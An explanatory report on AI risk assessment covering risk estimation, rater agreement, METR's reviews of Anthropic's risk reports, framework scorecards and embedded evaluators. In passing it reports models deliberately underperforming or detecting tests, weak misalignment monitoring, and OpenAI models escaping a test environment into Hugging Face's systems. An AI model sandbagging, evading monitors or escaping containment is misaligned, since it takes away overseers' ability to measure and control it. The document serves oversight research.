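*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for assessing general-purpose AI systems. Assessors look for hazards in the system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

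Suppose a company compares two risks from one model, and values preventing a death at $10 million:

| Risk | Probability per year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Faulty decisions on benefits | 10% to 100% | $1 million to $10 million | $100,000 to $10 million |

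The two risks come out equal, but many people would worry more about the pathogen. A company could reflect this by raising each harm to a power slightly above 1 before multiplying. With a power of 1.2, the pathogen risk counts for about six times as much as the other, because its harm is 10,000 times larger. Choosing the power is a moral judgement, as is choosing the $10 million figure.

The main objection is that the inputs are guesses, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede much of this. The method traditionally relies on records of past failures, which don't exist for new AI capabilities. Engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this with a neural network. An AI system may also fail in a way its designers didn't list, so the total may leave out the most important risk.

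Multiplying estimates compounds their uncertainty. If a pathway has four steps and each estimate could be anywhere in a tenfold range, the product could be anywhere in a 10,000-fold range. Independent errors would partly cancel, and 90% of results would lie within a range about 80-fold wide. But if the same analyst makes all four estimates, a general tendency to worry too much or too little will affect every one.

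Still, a wide range can be enough for a decision. Suppose a filter would remove 90% of the pathogen risk in the table, preventing between $90,000 and $9 million of expected harm a year. If it costs $50,000 a year, it is worth buying even at the low end of that range. If it costs $1 million, the company needs better evidence for the estimates that produce the range.

Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than absolute figures because guesses common to both estimates cancel out. A filter that lets through 1% of attackers leaves half the risk of one that lets through 2%, whether 20 groups attack or 2,000. This assumes that both filters stop the same kinds of attacker. Probabilistic risk assessment is therefore more useful for choosing between versions of a model or sets of safeguards than for showing that a model falls below a fixed limit.

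The other rules contain guesses too. Equal weights in an average imply that every dimension matters equally, and a matrix's cut-offs imply that a small step across a line changes how serious a risk is. Probabilistic risk assessment at least makes its guesses explicit, so critics can challenge them one by one. However, numbers can make a report card look more certain than it is, so the totals should be reported with their ranges.

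### Overall risk under the EU Code

The EU Code requires a judgement on overall risk but gives no rule for reaching it. The European Commission also wants each separate risk to be acceptable, so any unacceptable risk is in effect a veto, and exceptional safety against cyberattacks can't make up for an unacceptable risk of a biological attack. A model can also fail the overall judgement even if every separate risk is acceptable.

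A provider may be unable to combine its risk estimates if they are in different formats. For example, if it describes its manipulation risk as "moderate" and its biological risk as a probability distribution, it can't add them until it converts one to the other's format.

When the estimates are probabilities of comparable catastrophes, the provider can put bounds on the combined probability without knowing how the risks are related. The chance of at least one catastrophe lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all. For four risks of 1 in 10,000 each, that chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,500. A cautious provider can use the sum, which in this case overstates the risk by at most a factor of four, a small error compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

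If a provider wrote a formula for overall risk into its framework before it had results for a new model, the provider would find it harder to pick a rule just to let the model pass.

### When to leave the profile uncombined

Sometimes a choice needs no combination rule. If one version of a model is at least as good as another on every rating and better on at least one, it is the safer choice under any sensible weights. Developers should look for such cases first, because they can settle them without deciding how to trade one harm against another.

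Separate ratings are also better when readers have different decisions to make. A drug company and a bank may want the same model but care about different failures. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones into one index. Separate results like those from Gray Swan suit both companies better than that index.

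Engineers need the full profile of ratings because each rating helps them identify a different repair. "High risk overall" could mean that the filter is weak, that an agent has too many permissions, or that the model tends to ignore restrictions. An engineer who saw only the verdict might spend a month on the filter when removing one permission would have been enough.

Disagreement about values is another reason not to combine ratings. If regulators, patients and developers disagree about how much privacy to give up for better medical advice, a weighted mean will reflect the values of whoever chose the weights. It is more honest to publish the separate ratings and let the people responsible for the decision defend their choice.

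For the release decision, it seems best to apply the veto first and then compare the expected harm of the remaining options. Suppose a company requires the filter on its model, an invented one called Heron, to stop at least 95% of weapons requests. When Heron has web search, the filter stops only 90%, so the company rules out that version, however useful search would be. It can still release Heron without search, either to everyone or only to customers whose identity it has checked. Both options meet every limit, so the company can compare their expected harms and benefits without letting convenience offset a weak defence against weapons requests.

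## Whether different assessors reach the same rating, and whether it is right

A rule that a filter must stop at least 95% of weapons requests protects people only if the measured percentage is accurate. If a second team found that Heron's filter stopped 88%, the release decision would depend on which team the company had hired.

A rating is reliable if assessors working separately give the same system the same rating, and valid if the rating matches the real risk. A scale can be reliable without being valid. For example, a framework might rate a model's biological risk as high if the model has more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained network) and as low otherwise. Assessors would always agree, but they would give a low rating to a 20-billion-parameter model trained on virology papers and a high rating to a much larger model that could only translate novels.

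When assessors disagree about a system's rating, they can't all be right. If two assessors disagree about 30% of systems, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, an average of at least 15% each. Studies of agreement can therefore show that ratings are bad, but can't prove that they are right.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, but it can mislead. Suppose two assessors each rate the same 100 AI systems as high or low risk:

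| | Second assessor: high | Second assessor: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First assessor: low | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 systems, which sounds impressive. But each of them rated 90% of the systems as low, so they would often have agreed even if they had handed out those ratings at random. The agreement to expect from chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

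κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If each assessor had rated half of the systems as high and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

The low value reflects real disagreement about which systems are high risk. Fifteen of the systems received a high-risk rating from at least one assessor, and the assessors agreed on only five of those. Most AI systems are low risk, so assessors can agree on a high percentage of ratings while disagreeing about most of the systems that any of them considers high risk.

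For scales with more than two levels, weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between low and high more than one between low and medium.

### How well experts agree

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding test of agreement about AI safety in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Three psychiatrists separately rated the same 360 answers, which four language models had written in response to invented messages from people with mental health problems. All three used the same instructions and a rubric of eight factors.

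The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when ratings vary mainly because the answers differ and close to 0 when they vary mainly because the raters differ. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. It was 0.19 for the severity of harm and 0.16 for the likelihood of harm, the two components of a risk rating. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

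More raters wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the disagreement wasn't random. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Suppose one gives an answer a 1 because it doesn't direct the person to a crisis line, and another gives it a 5 because it keeps the person talking. Their average of 3 would rate the answer as mediocre, though neither psychiatrist thinks it is.

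Three raters are a small sample, and psychiatry is an unusually hard field. Jafari and colleagues note that in trials of the standard American manual of mental disorders, kappas for clinicians diagnosing real patients ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. But assessors who rate loss of control have no diagnostic manual and no past catastrophes to learn from, so they would probably not agree much better on severity and likelihood.

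Classifying past incidents seems easier. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which AI affected children and reports how well coders agreed on a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm, but only moderate for how the AI had failed and for whether a case deserved a "worst-case" flag. The coders then discussed their differences and settled on final labels. This is a reasonable way to produce a dataset, but anyone who uses only the final labels can't see which ones the coders had disputed.

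A language model can rate incidents much more cheaply than people can. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its incident classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published figures. The claim means little without them, because the classifier would be very good if two experts had a kappa of 0.8 but would only match a low standard if they had a kappa of 0.3. The same classifier also rates all of the tracker's roughly 1,600 incidents, so if it tends to underrate psychological harm, it will do so throughout, and rerunning it won't reveal the error.

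Many researchers don't measure agreement between assessors, or don't report it. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training models with human feedback, most of which gave no agreement statistics. Developers could test their own scales with modest effort by having two teams independently rate the same 50 systems, then publishing the kappa for each dimension.

### Replacing estimates with observable facts

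Asking assessors fewer questions that call for judgement can improve agreement. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose replacing direct estimates of likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors. They wrote an example set for organisations outside the technology industry that use AI.

Their scheme replaces an assessor's guess about how likely a hiring system is to discriminate with questions about whether anyone has tested it for bias, whether this is a new kind of use, how diverse the affected people are, and how often similar incidents have occurred. For impact, the assessor would ask how many people a biased decision would reach and how hard it would be to put right. The assessor then adds up the scores for the answers.

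Murphy and Matthews have good reasons to distrust direct estimates. Teams under pressure to launch a product tend to underestimate its risks, and later estimates often drift towards the first number anyone mentions. Murphy and Matthews also try to avoid counting one fact twice. A complicated system can be both more likely to fail and more harmful when it does, so they count the model's complexity towards likelihood and the system's autonomy towards impact.

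This should make ratings more reliable, because two people can check the same file to see whether a bias test took place. Validity is harder to establish. A company that investigates complaints carefully will find more past incidents than one that ignores them, so it could get a worse score on that factor. Adding the scores also lets many harmless answers offset a serious one. To find out whether the 64 factors predict harm, researchers would need to score many organisations and later compare the scores with what went wrong.

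Assessors from outside the company should have less reason to be lenient. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype process for them. They use "assurance" for an assessment that examines how an organisation built a system as well as how the system performs, and that can take place throughout the system's life. The prototype has four parts:

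- a table that lists who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for everyone from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects
- a rubric, called a maturity matrix, that compares the work and its results with best practice
- a template for the final report, adapted from business accounting

Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems, a tool that labels documents for a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the process is sound, works in different kinds of organisation and uncovers problems specific to each system, but they want larger and longer studies.

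These trials mainly tested whether the process is practical and useful. To test reliability, two teams would have to assess the same housing tool separately and compare their rubric scores. Kim and colleagues also do not try to prove that good process leads to good results, and rely on the widespread belief that it does. Because the rubric covers results too, an agency with excellent paperwork and unfair housing decisions should still score badly on part of it.

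### Checking ratings against what happens

The most direct test of validity is to compare ratings with later events, and experts don't always do well on it. A meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite found that clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance, even though clinicians can meet patients and read their medical histories.

Ratings of catastrophic AI risk can't be compared with actual catastrophes, because there have been none. Suppose ten developers each state that their models have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and ten years pass without one. The chance of this was about 90% if the developers were right, and still 37% if the true risk was ten times as high. This record would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, and the developers would have replaced their models many times in those ten years.

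Smaller harms leave more evidence against which to check ratings. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in applications that use language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of such risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Agreement between the two, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so it might be no better than chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, was first in the expert ranking but 12th in the incident ranking. Misinformation was 13th in the expert ranking and second in the incident ranking.

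The experts may still be right. A false answer is easier to notice than instructions planted in a document, which a company may never discover. Experts may also rank a risk highly because of how attackers could soon exploit it.

An incident count depends on how readily people report a harm, how many people use the technology, and how often each use goes wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how much this can distort the record. They searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users who had asked for support. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

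Chatbots surely didn't become thousands of times more dangerous in a year. Of the 12 entries, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. A single company's disclosure can evidently change the count far more than any change in the underlying risk could.

Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate if the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. Many estimates of catastrophic risk would exceed that limit. In the earlier example of a biological attack, the highest plausible answer was 729 times the lowest. A developer can still use such a range to compare safeguards, but it is too wide to validate a rating of "low".

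### Tests that run out of difficulty

Ratings of capability seem easier to validate, because an assessor can watch a model succeed or fail. A success is good evidence that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw it out or that the model held back.

A test can also fail to show the limit of a model's abilities because it is too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not set an upper limit from the results and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it also based this on trends from earlier models and information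 from Anthropic.

AI assessors who use the same test can agree on a rating that is wrong. This can happen if the model is too capable for the test to measure, deliberately performs below its ability, or detects that it is being tested. Using several different tests may lower the measured agreement, but an error in one is then less likely to affect every rating.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's ratings

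Outsiders can also check the reasoning behind a rating. METR did this for Anthropic three times in 2026, and repeatedly accepted the company's conclusion about risk while criticising its argument for that conclusion.

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating in May but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

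In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. The report lists several ways these claims could fail. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

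*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

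Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, which makes their criticism more credible. The agreement on "low" is still weaker evidence than it looks, because Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Someone reading another assessor's report will usually miss whatever its writers failed to measure, which a second assessor can catch by testing the model separately.

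How long a rating stays accurate also depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because a model is well aligned, similar training might make the next one safe too. If it is low because the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the rating could be out of date as soon as the company trains a more capable one.

### Whether an imperfect common scale still helps

Given these weaknesses, assessors might do better to replace the levels with written explanations of their views. The best argument for keeping the levels is that even a flawed scale makes disagreement visible. Anthropic's R&D threshold, a doubled pace of progress, is a good example.

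In public, Anthropic put the speed-up below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR, which thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could make such a precise objection only because Anthropic had given a number. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers still agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

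Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers most of what companies say about loss of control too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so she thinks they need much more published evidence before they can usefully audit companies against a standard. Publishing the evidence would also let other scientists judge whether the evaluators did their work well.

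The R&D dispute supports her on this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could speed up rival developers. That may be a legitimate reason, especially if one worries that AI is advancing too fast. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore see that the company and its reviewer disagree about whether the figure had reached 2, but they have little means of deciding who is right.

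A common scale can also conceal disagreement. Anthropic and METR both rated the risk from misalignment as low, but they disagreed about how much the safeguards and alignment training contributed, and about whether the evidence could rule out misalignment. Separate ratings would have shown this, because METR's would have listed limited capability, uncertain propensity and weaker monitoring than the public evidence implied. Readers would then have known to ask for a new assessment when Anthropic trained a more capable model.

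## What developers do with these frameworks

Careful ratings and outside reviews protect people only if companies act on them. A company can publish a framework and ignore it. It can also follow its framework exactly without changing a decision, for example if its thresholds are so high that no model reaches them. There is plenty of public evidence about what companies have published, less about whether they follow it, and very little about whether it changes their decisions.

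### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, produced the most detailed scoring of the published documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 25% for partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

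| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
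| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row combines the best treatment of each criterion found in any framework. A company could therefore score three times the median just by adopting commitments its competitors have already made.

All twelve companies scored 10% or less on processes for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they will tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do, not safeguards. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

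The totals are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, and Campos also worked on the scoring. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore measures its distance from the team's own ideal and doesn't mean that its safeguards are a third as good as they should be. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework.

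Anthropic's lead depends on weighting all the dimensions equally. If risk analysis counted twice as much as each other dimension, OpenAI would lead by 32.2% to 31.6%. The comparison is also out of date, because the team scored Anthropic's policy as of May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped some of its firmest commitments.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on what they do as well as what they promise. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. The 37 indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower policies and military use. Seven outside experts gave each company a grade from A to F in six domains, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

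| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
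| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Existential safety, which covers plans for preventing extreme risks such as loss of control, was the weakest domain. The index also grades companies on harms their models already cause. This is largely why xAI finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud despite beating both on risk assessment and safety frameworks. xAI got an F for current harms, while the other two each got a C-. An investor worried about lawsuits would need to look at different columns of the table than a government worried about weapons.

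Letter grades remove still more information. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and received a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, though its score may have barely changed.

Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI scoring but far behind it in the index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they gave credit only for commitments in the framework itself, and that Meta describes more explicitly how harms could come about and how it will monitor models after release. Other assessments also count safety research and reports on individual models. Both rankings can be right because the SaferAI scoring rates the framework document, while the index rates the company.

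Readers can check the SaferAI scores more easily than the Future of Life Institute's grades, because Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the seven experts agreed.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Outsiders can easily check a promise to publish something. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, released in August, no longer included them.

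Anthropic has a better record on publication. It has released the risk reports its policy requires and let METR review them, although METR found that the evidence in one report did not adequately support the report's conclusion.

Most promises concern things that outsiders can't see, such as how hard testers tried to draw out a capability or whether managers overruled their safety staff. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong practices and a thin framework will score worse than one with weak practices and a detailed framework. Even the written frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final say. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety advisory group.

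Some developers also promise outside evaluation in wording so loose that they could release a model without any outside tests and still claim to have kept their word. According to GovAI's paper on embedded assessments, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both promise it "as appropriate", while OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that gave a rare view of several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, so that METR could assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could cause harm by pursuing goals of their own. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

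### Decisions that a rating changed

The clearest public case of a developer acting on a risk rating is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for CBRN weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was over the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it was. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary protections. The two models had different ratings and got different safeguards, which is good evidence that the rating affected Anthropic's choice of safeguards.

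Google DeepMind had a similar case that August, when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the early warning threshold for CBRN risk. The company sets this threshold below the critical level to give itself time to prepare. It took precautions and released the model.

In both cases the company still released the model to customers, but the assessment changed the conditions of the release. Public documents don't show whether either company would have added the same safeguards without a framework.

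Anthropic went further in 2026, when it restricted access to its Mythos model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June, Anthropic offered the public a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company's own framework didn't require the restriction on Mythos, which is one of the most significant on a release so far. Anthropic deserves credit for the decision, but nobody could have predicted it from the policy.

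The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, and later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. These cases show that releases can be stopped, but they are weak evidence about what companies' frameworks achieve because the government intervened.

A framework could have its greatest effect by making a company pause development. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Neither company has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

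The public cases are also a biased sample. A company would have little reason to announce that it had cancelled a model because of a bad rating, and even less to announce that it had ignored the rating, so outsiders can't tell how often either happens.

### Responses to outside findings

When outsiders find a problem, they usually publish it, so researchers can at least look for a response. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published in November 2026, is the largest attempt to do this. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and narrowed them down:

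| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about the most advanced models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those of the 179 without a specific, proportionate public response | 154 |

A company's action counted as a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. By this standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

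The 14% is best read as a minimum. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, perhaps because a description would help attackers, or it may announce the fix without crediting the people who found the weakness. In March 2026, for example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. METR gave its 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to some of its own staff, and published more detailed findings only in May (METR, 2026). A count of public responses in April would have missed anything Anthropic had done about the vulnerabilities.

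Evaluators could get closer to the true rate by repeating the original tests. If an attack from one of the 154 unanswered findings no longer works, the company has probably fixed the weakness or replaced the model with one that doesn't have it. If the attack still works a year later, the company probably did nothing effective. Companies could make these repeat tests unnecessary by publishing a list of the findings they have received and the date they dealt with each.

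### Evaluators inside the company

In the most serious incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development than the nearly finished stage, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, so outside tests of a nearly finished model wouldn't have caught it.

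As a remedy, GovAI proposes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees who do similar work. GovAI argues that these evaluators could examine sensitive systems without taking data off the premises, follow up on surprises as they arise, and find weaknesses before they cause an incident. If an incident did happen, the evaluators would already know the systems. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

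Evaluators hosted by a company may see trade secrets or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and they take up staff time. GovAI proposes managing these problems with vetting, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a narrow right to redact. The company would have to give a specific reason whenever it refused a request for access. Evaluators would take unresolved concerns to the board and, in the most serious cases, to a government body.

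The early trials were small. The March exercise at Anthropic involved one person. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic made a longer-term arrangement in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It explained that publishing some safety-relevant information would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. The six team members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six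 évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations with separate tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
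| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during the run, its transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use |

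The arrangements differ in how independent they are. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. Goodfire mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the pilots don't provide it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before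 any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's objection is serious. Employees can tell an evaluator which tests staff don't trust or which monitor was offline last month. An evaluator who can speak only to approved employees is less likely to hear about such problems.

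### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators' reports are useful to the public only if readers can tell what is missing from them. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on that material, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

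Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

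Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it, but it isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests detect deception well in a released model but badly in a newer internal one, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn this from the unredacted report. The public would read only about the released model. Transluce could state that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know in which direction.

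### Who writes the tests and who grades them

Even when outside evaluators are involved, companies still choose most of the thresholds, design most of the tests, and decide whether a model has passed. They also lose money when it fails. Their assessments may be honest, but these conflicts of interest give others reason not to rely on them.

Embedded evaluators don't fully answer this objection. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that it can be independent in practice, but social ties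 could still influence which questions its staff think to ask.

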